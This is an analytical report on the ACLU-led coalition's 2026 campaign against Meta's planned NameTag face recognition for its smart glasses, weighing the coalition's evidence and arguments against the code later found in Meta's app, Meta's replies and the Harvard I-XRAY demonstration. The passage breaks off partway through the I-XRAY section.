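# The civil rights coalition's case against face recognition in Meta's smart glasses

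## The April 2026 letter and the feature it opposes

Meta sells glasses with a camera, microphones and an AI assistant in the frame. On 13 April 2026, a coalition of 75 US organisations led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and asked the company to drop a planned face recognition feature that would name the people the wearer looks at. Meta calls the feature NameTag internally. The coalition argued that NameTag would endanger abuse survivors, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people and many others, and that no safeguard could fix it. Meta has never switched the feature on for its customers, so most of the dispute concerns harms that people predict from what has already happened with similar products.

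Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. In March 2026, EssilorLuxottica (2026) described a range consisting of the Ray-Ban Meta, two Oakley models for athletes, and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, the first with a screen inside the lens. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025, and the company's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) shows that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled again in the second quarter of 2026. Meta added an audio-only Ray-Ban without a camera in September 2026, according to *Meta unveils lightweight VR glasses and camera-free AI glasses at Connect 2026* (Aouf, 2026).

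On models that have a capture light, this small white light on the front of the frame comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. It is the main way for bystanders to learn that the camera is running. But the AI assistant can use the camera to analyse the wearer's surroundings without the light coming on, as Kimery (2026) pointed out in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*.

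### How software puts a name to a face

Face recognition software identifies a person by comparing a face in an image with stored faces. It first finds the face, then computes a faceprint, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) reported that researchers found face recognition code in the phone app for Meta's glasses in June 2026, and that Meta removed the code within days. The code used 2,048 numbers per face, according to Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*.

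To identify someone from a faceprint, the software also needs a gallery, which is a set of stored faceprints with labels such as names or account links. Two faceprints of the same person are never identical, because light, angle and age all change a picture, so the software scores how close they are. Whoever runs the software chooses a match threshold, the score above which it treats two faceprints as the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the software takes one person for another, while raising it makes the software miss more people it should recognise.

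Someone who unlocks a phone with their face is in effect claiming to be its owner, and the software checks that claim against one stored faceprint. Engineers call this one-to-one matching, or verification. NameTag would instead do one-to-many matching, or identification, which names an unknown person by comparing their faceprint with every entry in the gallery. That person has not claimed an identity and may not know that a camera is pointed at them.

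False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If it checks a stranger against a gallery of 500 friends, the chance that it mistakes the stranger for one of them is about 1 in 2,000. With a gallery of ten million and the same threshold, each stranger would match about ten wrong people on average. (If p is the error rate for one comparison and N is the number of faceprints in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N, treating the comparisons as independent.) A large gallery therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which causes the software to miss more true matches.

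The software also processes the faces of people who are not in the gallery, even though it returns no name for them. To determine that a passer-by is not one of the wearer's friends, it must first compute a faceprint of the passer-by and compare it with the friends' faceprints.

### What The New York Times reported

The New York Times first reported the plan on 13 February 2026, in an article that also ran in the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). Four people involved with the plans told the Times that Meta intended to add the feature as soon as that year. It would let wearers identify people and get information about them through the AI assistant. According to three of those people, Zuckerberg wanted face recognition to make the assistant more useful and to set the glasses apart from upcoming rivals, including OpenAI's. Meta had considered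 the idea for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but decided against it because of technical problems and ethical concerns.

Meta had not yet decided whom the glasses would recognise. Two sources described two options. One was to recognise people the wearer already knows through a connection on a Meta platform. The other was to also identify people the wearer may not know but who have a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans said the feature would not let wearers look up anyone they came across, as a universal face recognition tool would.

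The two options use very different galleries. A gallery of connections mostly holds people whose names the wearer could have recalled with some effort, while a gallery of public accounts holds strangers. Someone with a public Instagram account has agreed to let strangers see their posts, but not to let a stranger on a train find their account by pointing a camera at them. A person with no Meta account would presumably be in neither gallery.

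The passage that did Meta the most damage came from a May 2025 internal document written in Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses. The document acknowledged that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks" and set out a plan to offer NameTag first to attendees of a conference for blind people, then to the general public. Meta planned to launch "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups it expected to attack it "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

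The memo is weak evidence of when Meta will launch the feature. Meta did not launch it at the conference in 2025, the Times noted that the plans could change, and Next Reality rightly treats the document as internal planning rather than a confirmed schedule. The memo is stronger evidence of attitudes at Meta. Staff foresaw serious opposition and counted their opponents' distraction as a point in favour of the date, which anyone asked to rely on Meta's own safeguards has reason to remember.

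The Times report, as carried by the Oman Observer, also says that Meta relaxed its privacy review process in January 2025. An earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires the company to review every new or changed product for privacy risks. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, told colleagues that the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," Millan said, referring to Zuckerberg. The report also describes a later product, which Meta calls "super sensing" glasses. These would run cameras and sensors continually to keep a record of the wearer's day. Face recognition would be a key feature, used for instance to remind the wearer of a task when a colleague walks up. Zuckerberg had questioned whether such glasses should keep the light on or use some other signal.

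Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach "if and before" it released anything.

### Two letters in two weeks

On the day the story appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, asked the FTC and state enforcers to investigate, according to a 13 April statement from EPIC (2026). Three Democratic senators, Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, then wrote to Meta for information, according to an earlier notice from EPIC (2026). They asked how Meta would obtain consent, handle biometric data, test for bias and prevent misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*.

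The first coalition letter came on 31 March 2026. The Consumer Federation of America and the women's rights group UltraViolet Action organised it, and it had 64 signatories, two of them individuals. They sent it to Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House, the FTC, the Department of Justice, several state attorneys general and the leaders of congressional committees. *Meta Rayban Letter* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) is short and angry. The signatories warn that face recognition would help "scammers, blackmailers, stalkers, child abusers, and authoritarian regimes" and pose a risk to national security. The April letter mentions neither blackmail nor national security.

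Much of the March letter is about the glasses as they already were. It calls the capture light "barely noticeable" and easy to disable, and cites reporting that human moderators around the world could see what wearers record. The point about disabling is now somewhat out of date. Meta now says that current glasses switch the camera off when something blocks the light, and in July it said it was extending this to physical tampering, according to Next Reality. Neither measure addresses the wider complaint that most bystanders will not notice or understand a small white light.

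The April letter, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published, is longer, has footnotes and makes specific demands. It went to Zuckerberg, with copies to Meta's chief product officer and the chief executive of EssilorLuxottica. The national ACLU led the effort with its Massachusetts and New York branches. The letter has 75 signatories, including the ACLU. Eleven of those are the ACLU and its state or regional affiliates, and at least a dozen are Massachusetts groups, so the total is weaker evidence of national breadth than it might seem. The signatories still represent a wide range of causes, and include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the National Organization for Women, the New York State Coalition Against Domestic Violence, Planned Parenthood's advocacy arm in Massachusetts, the National Network for Arab American Communities and several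 LGBTQ+ organisations. Fourteen groups signed both letters, counting UltraViolet and UltraViolet Action as one.

Labour groups also signed the letter: the Massachusetts AFL-CIO (the state's union federation), AFT Massachusetts (a teachers' union), the Boston Teachers Union and one other teachers' local. The letter opens by listing worker rights among the signatories' causes, but contains very little about workers as such. The signatories do not discuss managers wearing the glasses on a shop floor, or employers using them to pick out union organisers. The closest passages concern company executives and people who work in controversial fields. The signatories also do not mention pupils filming and naming their teachers, which might well worry a teachers' union.

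### Whom the coalition says the glasses would endanger

The coalition argues that face recognition in glasses would threaten everyone, and some groups far more than others. The support it offers for this claim varies considerably from group to group.

The evidence about women and girls concerns Meta's glasses without face recognition. The signatories cite an August 2025 Washington Post report in which teenage girls described their fear of classmates who wear the glasses in school, and a February 2026 CNN report on men who covertly film women and upload the videos. They also cite advocates' warnings, reported by The Independent, that such technology helps abusers locate and track people. The further inference, which seems modest, is that a man who already films strangers would also use a tool that named them.

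In its argument about immigrants, the coalition also cites an observed use of the glasses, writing that "agents" of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have worn them during domestic operations. Its source is a 404 Media article whose title mentions one agent at one raid in Los Angeles. From this, the signatories argue that CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use NameTag to automate the targeting of Latino, Asian and Black immigrants, and to watch protesters, human rights observers and critics of the government. They offer no evidence that either agency had asked for this, and two of their demands are requests for information.

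The letter's evidence on race concerns face recognition in general. It cites a 2019 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, for the claim that these systems misidentify Black and East Asian faces more often than white ones, and a 2021 journal article for the claim that such errors have led to false arrests of Black people. The footnotes on LGBTQ+ people show that the group faces danger in general, but don't concern glasses or face recognition. The advocacy organisation GLAAD linked hate incidents in 2024 to at least 84 injuries and 10 deaths, and in a survey by GLAAD and UltraViolet 75% of LGBTQ respondents reported more harmful content since Meta loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025. These figures suggest that being identified by a stranger is more dangerous for LGBTQ+ people, but they don't help estimate how often that would happen.

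For other groups, the coalition describes scenarios without citing sources. Opponents of abortion or IVF could wait outside a clinic and identify everyone who enters. "Corporate dissidents" could find and harass the leaders of pharmaceutical, insurance or oil companies. Politicians and their staff would lose the ability to travel in relative anonymity.

| Group | Harm the coalition alleges | Evidence it cites |
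|---|---|---|
| Women, girls and abuse survivors | Stalkers and abusers identify, find and follow them | Washington Post on girls' fears; CNN on covert filming; advocates' warnings in The Independent |
| Children | Abusers identify and track them | None beyond the school report above |
| Immigrants | Federal agents automate their targeting | 404 Media on a CBP agent in Meta glasses |
| Protesters, observers, government critics | Surveillance that deters speech | None specific |
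| LGBTQ+ people | Outing, harassment, violence | GLAAD incident figures; GLAAD and UltraViolet survey |
| Religious minorities | Harassment and violence | None |
| Black, Brown, Asian and Indigenous people | False matches, false arrests, heavier policing | 2019 government test; 2021 journal article |
| Abortion and IVF patients | Opponents identify them at clinics | None |
| Executives, politicians, staff in disputed fields | Harassment, loss of anonymity | None |
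| Everyone in public | Strangers learn name, address, job, health | Times report on the Harvard demonstration |

Only the demonstration in the last row combines the two technologies. In 2024, two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway. PimEyes is a face search engine, which takes a photo of a face and returns web pages that show it.

The signatories write that all these are "not edge cases or hypothetical harms" but predictable consequences. Calling them predictable is defensible, but the quoted claim is too strong because they are still predictions. The coalition cites no case of harm from NameTag, which ordinary users have never had. Its evidence is about related things: glasses without face recognition, face recognition without glasses, and one demonstration by students who meant no harm.

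The claim that NameTag would let any wearer "surveil and profile every person they encounter" is a bigger stretch. Sources in the Times report, which the coalition cites, ruled out a universal look-up tool. The narrower option would let a wearer identify only their own connections, and the wider one would let them identify people with public accounts. The ACLU of Massachusetts repeats the stronger version in its press release, describing glasses that identify "any strangers in their vicinity". Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations*, which covered the letter, noted that the feature seemed unable to identify strangers who don't have a Meta account.

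The coalition could reasonably reply that the plans were unsettled, that public accounts would cover a great many strangers, and that enlarging a gallery is easier than building one. These points support a claim about what NameTag might become, but the letter presents it as what NameTag would do. The difference matters for particular groups. For example, an abortion opponent outside a clinic would gain almost nothing from a gallery of their own friends, but a good deal from a gallery of public Instagram accounts.

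"Profile" also involves a further step. NameTag would return a name or an account with some information attached, and a wearer would need other data to find an address, marital status or income. The coalition points to the large amount of data that Meta and other technology companies hold, and writes that stalkers "could conceivably" find these details. The hedge is appropriate because nothing in the Times report suggests that Meta meant to show wearers anyone's address or health information.

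### The red line as an argument

A red line, in the coalition's sense, is a use that society should rule out altogether instead of permitting it with safeguards. The reasoning is spread across several pages of the letter that the ACLU of Massachusetts published. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Bystanders cannot meaningfully consent to identification by someone else's glasses.
2. Stalking, harassment and abusive surveillance are predictable results of releasing the feature.
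3. No design change, opt-out or other safeguard can remove those dangers.
4. A company must not release a product that predictably exposes people to serious harm without their consent, if no safeguard can remove the danger.
5. So Meta must not release the feature.

The fourth step is never stated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The first premise is strong where strangers are concerned. The coalition writes that there is "no way to obtain meaningful consent of all people impacted", and one-to-many matching software does have to compute a faceprint before it can check whether the face belongs to someone who agreed. A critic quoted in Biometric Update's *FTC asked to investigate Meta facial recognition smart glasses plan* made the same point about bystanders who do not use Meta's products, saying that the company has no relationship with them through which it could ask. Meta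 could, however, obtain consent from everyone in the gallery of faces that the software searches. If the glasses could name only people who had enrolled, other bystanders could still object to being scanned, but not to being identified to a stranger. Some people will regard the scan itself as a wrong, but it is a much smaller one, and not the one that most of the letter describes.

On the second premise, some wearers would very likely misuse a naming feature, since seven million pairs were sold in a year and men already use them to film women covertly. It is harder to say how much misuse there would be and how much of it would be new. The Harvard students needed only the camera from Meta, so a determined stalker has been able to identify strangers this way since 2024. The coalition argues that a built-in feature on an ordinary-looking product would give this ability to many people who would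 never assemble it themselves, which the signatories call "a far bigger threat". That is plausible, since convenience usually increases use, but they don't estimate how much misuse would grow.

The coalition's argument depends most on its third premise, which it supports least. The coalition writes that its concerns "cannot be resolved through product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards", but it does not examine the safeguards individually. The premise holds up well against the three considered here. An opt-out is clearly weak because it requires people to act against a product they may never have heard of, and people without a Meta account may have no way to opt out. A light on the glasses is weak if bystanders miss it, and weaker if the assistant can use the camera without turning the light on. Better accuracy would reduce false matches and the arrests that follow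 from them, but it would make things worse for anyone endangered by a correct match, such as a woman who has moved away from a violent partner.

The coalition's argument is weaker against a system that recognizes only a small gallery of people who have all agreed to be in it. That design would block most of the scenarios in the letter, which depend on naming strangers. One possible answer is that the limit would not last, and the memo, the relaxed privacy review and Meta's past settlements over face data are all relevant to that. The signatories write that consumers "have no reason to trust Meta". But this argument is about one company, and it fits poorly with their statement that the concerns reflect "the fundamental danger of the technology itself". If the objection rests on distrust of Meta, a company with a better record might be allowed to offer the feature.

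The other answer is that identification is itself wrong, whether or not a stalker ever uses it, which makes evidence about how often harm occurs irrelevant. Cody Venzke, a senior staff attorney at the ACLU, said in the ACLU of Massachusetts press release, "Your glasses should not know my name." This position is coherent and explains why the coalition talks of a red line. Taken literally, though, Venzke's rule would forbid glasses that recognise the wearer's sister with her permission. It therefore presumably needs an exception for consent, which brings the argument back to the small gallery.

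The fourth premise leaves out benefits. The letter does not mention people who might gain from the feature, although the Times had reported support from organisations that serve blind people. Someone who thinks a strong enough right is at stake will not want to weigh it against convenience. The coalition does not address the harder question of whether helping a blind person recognise a friend is merely a convenience.

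### The six demands

The coalition asked Meta to publicly make six long-term commitments. The main one is not to release NameTag or any other face recognition feature on any Meta wearable. The second is to disclose known cases in which people used Meta wearables for stalking, harassment, or domestic or sexual violence, and what Meta did about them. The third and fourth are to disclose past or current discussions with law enforcement agencies, including ICE and CBP, about agents' use of the devices or access to their data, and any internal plans to engage with such agencies. The fifth is to consult civil society, affected communities and independent privacy experts before deciding to build biometric identification into consumer devices. The last is to stop opposing privacy laws that would require explicit user consent before Meta collects or processes biometric data.

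The disclosure demands may be the most useful of the six, whether or not one agrees with the red line, because they would turn some of the coalition's predictions into questions of fact. Meta should know better than anyone how many stalking complaints it has received, and it doesn't have to decide anything about NameTag to say whether it has talked to ICE.

The fifth and sixth demands fit less neatly with the first. If Meta must never release face recognition on a wearable, there is little left to consult about on wearables. Perhaps the signatories had other consumer devices in mind, or wanted a fallback in case Meta refused the ban. A law requiring explicit *user* consent would, as worded, protect people who use Meta's products, while the red-line argument is mainly about people who don't.

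### Meta's reply

Meta responded the same day with a two-sentence statement emailed to Engadget, which added it to its article that afternoon. "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not," a spokesperson wrote, adding that if Meta were to release such a feature, it would take "a very thoughtful approach before rolling anything out".

The first sentence accurately described the products on sale in April 2026, though the spokesperson did not name the competitors. It also suggests a counter-argument that Meta did not develop, which is that if others already sell the capability, restraint by one company protects bystanders less than the coalition supposes. The second sentence leaves the decision open. Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks Its Smart Glasses Could Stalk People in a 'Thoughtful' Way* read it that way and pointed out that Meta could easily have said no. The wording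 is close to what Meta had told the Times in February, before either coalition had written to the company. It also presupposes that some careful version of the product would be acceptable, which contradicts the coalition's third premise.

The statement addressed none of the six demands. When Wired later reported that Meta had been in talks with Rank One, a developer of face recognition software, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied on X that what the company had been saying "for many months remains true and unchanged", according to Social Media Today.

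## The recognition software found in Meta's app

Parts of NameTag were already on customers' phones, switched off, when Meta told Engadget in April 2026 that it did not offer face recognition. Mehrotra and Cameron (2026) reported this on 4 June in *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code*, for the magazine WIRED. They found that Meta had added the code over several updates to Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. WIRED later reported that the earliest pieces dated from January, before The New York Times wrote about NameTag, and that the core components were in place by May.

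People had downloaded the app to more than 50 million phones, according to WIRED. Far fewer could have used NameTag, which requires the glasses. Meta's April statement would have led readers to think the company was still discussing the idea, when it was already partway through installing the software.

WIRED asked a researcher who goes by the name Buchodi to review the code. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reproduced the analysis. The foundation signed the April letter, so Quintin is independent of WIRED but not of the coalition. That connection matters less because other engineers could take apart the same version of the app and check the analysis.

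### How NameTag worked

WIRED and Buchodi found three machine-learning models in the app that run in sequence. The first finds the faces in an image from the glasses. The second aligns each face, which usually means rotating and scaling the picture until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, so that a tilted head is not mistaken for a different person. The third turns the aligned picture into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers. The phone then compares this faceprint with those in a gallery stored on the phone. If one is close enough, the app shows the alert "Person recognized".

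The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Think of a faceprint as an arrow whose direction depends on its numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give arrows that point almost the same way. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For faceprints a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

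Suppose that faceprints had three numbers instead of 2,048, and that the gallery held Ana, at (2, 1, 2), and Ben, at (−1, 2, 2). The glasses capture a face whose faceprint is (2, 2, 1). All three arrows have length 3, so each similarity is the sum of the products divided by 3 × 3 = 9. For Ana the sum is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which gives a similarity of about 0.89. For Ben it is −2 + 4 + 2 = 4, which gives about 0.44. With a match threshold of 0.7, the app would announce Ana. With a threshold of 0.9, it would announce nobody, even if the person was Ana in bad light.

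The extra numbers make it easier to tell strangers apart. With three-number faceprints, if the arrows pointed in random directions, more than a quarter of pairs would score as high as Ben. With 2,048 numbers, almost every pair would score between −0.1 and 0.1. Real faceprints are not random, and relatives or lookalikes score higher than that, but there is still much more room to separate people.

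Judging roughly by storage, a gallery on the phone is much better suited to recognizing people the wearer knows than to recognizing everybody. If the app keeps each number in four bytes, a common format, a faceprint takes about 8 kilobytes. A thousand acquaintances would fit in 8 megabytes, about as much as a few photos, but ten million people would need some 80 gigabytes, more than many phones have free. The limit isn't firm, since engineers can compress faceprints, and Meta could send each phone only the ones likely to be useful, such as those of people in the wearer's city.

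Buchodi also got the system to run and, according to WIRED, used it to recognise a photograph of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote about surveillance as an instrument of power. Ordinary users could not have done this without specialised tools. Buchodi presumably added Foucault's entry to the gallery, because nobody found that Meta had supplied any entries.

The test is good evidence that the pieces worked together, which a list of code libraries could not show. It is not evidence of accuracy, because one success is compatible with almost any error rate, and if the stored faceprint came from the same photograph, the similarity would automatically have been 1. The test helps the coalition mainly because it rebuts one possible reply to the April letter, that NameTag was just a vague idea in an old memo.

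### The faces it did not recognise

Most of the coalition's letter concerns people whom the glasses would name, but the code also raised a problem for people the software could not identify. When the phone found no match for a face, the software would crop the face out of the image and save the crop, with its faceprint, in a folder called "pending". WIRED reported that the app would index these faces and keep them on the phone for future processing.

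NameTag would have kept a passer-by's faceprint even when it found no match, rather than deleting it at once. Depending on how often the software ran, a wearer who crossed a busy railway station might have ended up with a folder of strangers' faceprints ready for matching.

The folder may have a harmless purpose. If the wearer meets someone and then asks the glasses to remember them, the app needs a recent picture to attach the name to, so it has to keep unknown faces for at least a short time. Much depends on how long the app would have kept the pictures and whether the pictures would ever have left the phone. WIRED asked Meta both questions before publishing, but the company declined to answer them or eight others.

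The pending folder is probably the finding that helps the coalition most. In April, the signatories based their point about bystanders' consent on how face recognition works in general. They can now also cite a Meta design that kept more data than face recognition strictly requires. The folder would also undercut the most promising compromise, a gallery limited to people who have agreed to be in it, because the phone would still have been collecting faceprints of people who had not agreed.

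### Whose faces the gallery would hold

Most of the letter's scenarios depend on whether the glasses could name strangers, and the code did not show whether they could. WIRED and Buchodi could see that Meta's servers were meant to fill the gallery on each phone, but they could not tell whose faces Meta would put there or show that it had ever sent any identities to phones. Meta would not say whether it had already created the database of face profiles.

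The app contained a link for opening a recognised person's profile. If this meant a Facebook or Instagram profile, it would fit either option in the Times report, a gallery of the wearer's connections or one that also included public accounts. But the link could equally have opened a contact card inside the app.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described something different on a podcast on 8 July. According to WIRED, he said NameTag would identify "somebody you met in person with your glasses on who introduced themselves", or someone the wearer had told the glasses to remember. According to Hutchinson's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026), he also said Meta was exploring several uses for face recognition, including as a tool for visually impaired people.

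If NameTag worked as Bosworth described, a man could not use it to name a woman he had never met, and an abortion opponent could not use it to name patients outside a clinic. This would remove much of what the coalition fears from strangers. It would protect people less from those they know, since a violent former partner has already met the woman he is looking for. The wearer would also decide whom the glasses remember. In Bosworth's example, the wearer says "OK, this is David, remember this person" without needing David's agreement, and David may not have a Meta account through which he could object.

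Bosworth's description is also hard to reconcile with the code. If wearers build the gallery themselves, one introduction at a time, it is not obvious why Meta's servers would fill it. Perhaps the servers would only have backed up each wearer's own entries and copied them to a new phone, or Meta had narrowed its plans by July, or Bosworth was describing one version among several. Plaintiffs have since alleged in court that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for the glasses, as Kimery reported in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (2026). That would suggest a larger gallery, though Meta might only have used the photos to train the models.

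Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told WIRED that the company was exploring the feature, particularly in response to requests from blind and low-vision people, and that it was not building a link to "a central database of people in the world". This is the closest Meta has come to stating a limit. It rules out a universal look-up tool, as sources in the Times report already had, but does not clearly rule out a gallery of faceprints from public Instagram accounts. Meta could send some of those faceprints to each phone and still truthfully say that the glasses consult no central database. Daniels was also describing what Meta was building in July, and he made no promise about what it would build later.

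WIRED pointed out that nobody had accused Meta of using a central database. It suggested that Meta kept raising the subject for legal reasons, since matching faces on the phone might help the company argue that it complies with state biometric laws. That seems plausible, though Meta did not answer when WIRED asked for its reasons.

### Meta removes the code

On 5 June, the day after the first WIRED story, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition libraries, the NameTag matching process, the alert or the folder for unrecognised faces. WIRED found only fragments in the new version, such as a label in an internal debugging menu and a link to a recognised person's profile that no longer connected to anything.

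Meta's public response was combative. Andy Stone wrote on X that the company could hardly have answered questions about how NameTag would work, because "The feature doesn't exist!" Bosworth called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". Meta did not answer when WIRED asked what was misleading about it. WIRED's article had described the system as unreleased in its first full sentence, and about five weeks later Bosworth explained on a podcast how it would work. Stone's statement is true only if a feature does not exist until customers can use it, and in that sense it is irrelevant to the coalition's main demand, which was that Meta stop before customers could use the feature.

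Quintin and Alajaji credited the removal to public outcry. The timing makes this likely, although Meta did not say whether it had planned the change before the story came out. Stone told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory and that "No final decision has been made", according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). The removal therefore falls short of the permanent commitment the coalition had asked for.

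Meta could restore the code through an ordinary app update, which is how it first arrived. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing, because outsiders can take apart software that matches faces on the phone. They would see much less if Meta moved the matching to its own servers. This is awkward for privacy advocates, who would normally prefer faceprints to stay on the phone.

### The Rank One licence

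Besides NameTag, Meta tried recognition software from Rank One Computing, a company in Denver. In June, WIRED obtained a licence that Rank One had issued for a test version of the Meta AI app. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* called the licence the first known evidence of a business relationship between the two companies.

Rank One earns roughly 80% of its revenue from government clients. The US Marshals Service uses its software to confirm the identity of prisoners during transport, and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service has bought its video tool. The company also developed long-range recognition software for US Special Operations Command, which it said could identify a face from up to a kilometre away. Its chief executive used to run the FBI division that operates the bureau's biometric databases.

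The licence, which was still active when WIRED published, allows up to 10 million templates, the industry's word for stored faceprints. This is only an upper limit, and Meta may have taken a standard package, or it may have wanted a very large gallery for testing, since that is the direct way to find out how false matches increase with size. If Meta did plan to store that many faceprints, the number would suit a gallery of public accounts far better than the one Bosworth described, because nobody has met 10 million people.

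The licence also covers liveness detection, which checks that a camera is seeing a real person and not a photo or a mask. This is mainly useful for catching impostors, such as someone trying to unlock another person's device. It has little to do with naming a passer-by, so Meta may well have licensed more than NameTag needed. The 10 million figure is therefore little more than a reason to ask Meta what size of gallery it had in mind.

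A version of the app that Meta shipped to customers in June also contained dormant code for loading the Rank One licence and starting its software. Meta deleted the recognition systems from the app on 5 June. It would not tell WIRED why it had licensed the software, when its relationship with Rank One began or whether it was continuing.

The coalition worries that ICE and CBP would use NameTag against immigrants and protesters. The licence supports this argument less than Rank One's list of clients might suggest. Meta obtained software from a company that also supplies the police, but there is no sign that Meta sent it any faces, and a supplier does not normally see the pictures that a customer processes with its software. The licence does make the coalition's requests for disclosure look more reasonable, because Meta refused to discuss even an ordinary commercial relationship with a police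 and military supplier.

### Prototypes that record all day

The code found in June would have worked on whatever the glasses captured, and the "super sensing" glasses that the Times described would capture much more. By May 2025 Meta was testing an early version and trying to extend how long its glasses could run AI features from 30 minutes to several hours, according to reporting by The Information cited in Biometric Update's *Meta trims smart glasses privacy policy ahead of possible FRT integration*.

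MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* summarizes a July 2026 Financial Times report on prototypes that collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers can later ask the AI assistant what they saw or heard. At one photo every five seconds, a twelve-hour day would produce 8,640 photos. Meta might be able to bring the features to existing glasses through a software update. Executives did not want the capture light to come on while the features were running, though the plans could still change.

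One proposed design would extract metadata from the footage and audio and upload it to Meta's servers for the AI to search. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings. Supporters argue that this has fewer privacy implications, but that depends on what the metadata contains. If it included the names of people in view, Meta's servers would hold a log of whom the wearer met and when, which would be much easier to search than hours of video. Meta was also discussing whether to train its AI models on data from the glasses.

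Neither MacRumors nor *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentioned face recognition as part of these prototypes when summarising the Financial Times report. The February article in The New York Times made that connection, describing recognition as a key feature of super sensing. If Meta combined recognition with super sensing, the coalition's claim that wearers could "surveil" everyone they encounter would be much closer to the truth than it was for the code found in June. Whether wearers could also "profile" everyone would still depend on the gallery.

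In the same week as the Financial Times report, Meta announced tamper protection for the capture light on its second-generation glasses. Meta also said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offered to disable the light, and might ban their accounts or take legal action. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the tamper protection was a positive move but seemed at odds with the reported prototype. His point is hard to dispute, because a light that nobody can disable helps bystanders only when Meta chooses to turn it on, and the executives would prefer to leave it off in the mode that records the most. This supports the coalition's view that bystanders cannot rely on Meta's safeguards. Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it does not comment on internal prototypes.

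A Meta patent filing published on 13 August 2026 describes another use for face recognition. The system would identify the people in view, save a clip whenever one of them did something, such as picking up an object, and turn the clips into a highlight reel, according to *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026). One example is a dinner party. The system could also gauge the guests' interest and blur some of them, according to *Personne n'en veut, mais Meta continue d'insister avec la reconnaissance faciale* (Bada, 2026).

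Companies patent many things they never make, and filings often become public long after the work behind them, so this filing is poor evidence of what Meta will sell. It does indicate that people at Meta had considered uses for face recognition well beyond helping blind people, the use the company stressed in July. It adds little to the fears about strangers expressed in the letter, since most hosts already know their dinner guests.

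None of this had reached customers by Connect, Meta's annual conference, which opened on 23 September 2026. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists a third generation of the Ray-Ban Meta, which keeps its camera, among the announcements, but no face recognition and no promise to abandon it. Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026) that Zuckerberg used the keynote to argue for distributing AI widely with "the right checks and balances". The fullest account of Meta's position on NameTag is still the one Bosworth and Daniels gave in July, when the company was exploring the feature and had ruled out only the central database.

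## The Harvard demonstration: from a face to a home address

In 2024, Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio used Meta's glasses to identify strangers by name, well before anyone found recognition code in Meta's app. Their project, I-XRAY, is the main technical evidence in the letter that the ACLU of Massachusetts published. The coalition cites it to show that people can already use the glasses to identify subway passengers "in real time". The signatories also imagine stalkers and scammers learning a fellow passenger's address, income and health information.

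One of the strangers, Kashif Hoda, was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen, wearing the glasses, asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person who worked on "minority stuff for Muslims in India". Hoda worked in biotechnology but had once written on that subject as a journalist. He had not noticed the capture light, and he learned what had happened a month later, when a friend told him that he was in a viral video, according to The Star's *The glasses that know your name* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report.

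### How I-XRAY worked

I-XRAY combined products and services that were already publicly available. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and the students' program picked out the faces. PimEyes, a face search engine, then did the recognition. It searches billions of faces that the company found on the web and returns similar ones with links to the pages where they appear (Köver 2026, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*).

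These links might lead to a staff page or a local news story, and someone normally has to read the pages to work out who the person is. I-XRAY instead used a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to infer a name and occupation from the pages. According to the Times, this step and the use of the glasses were the project's main novelties.

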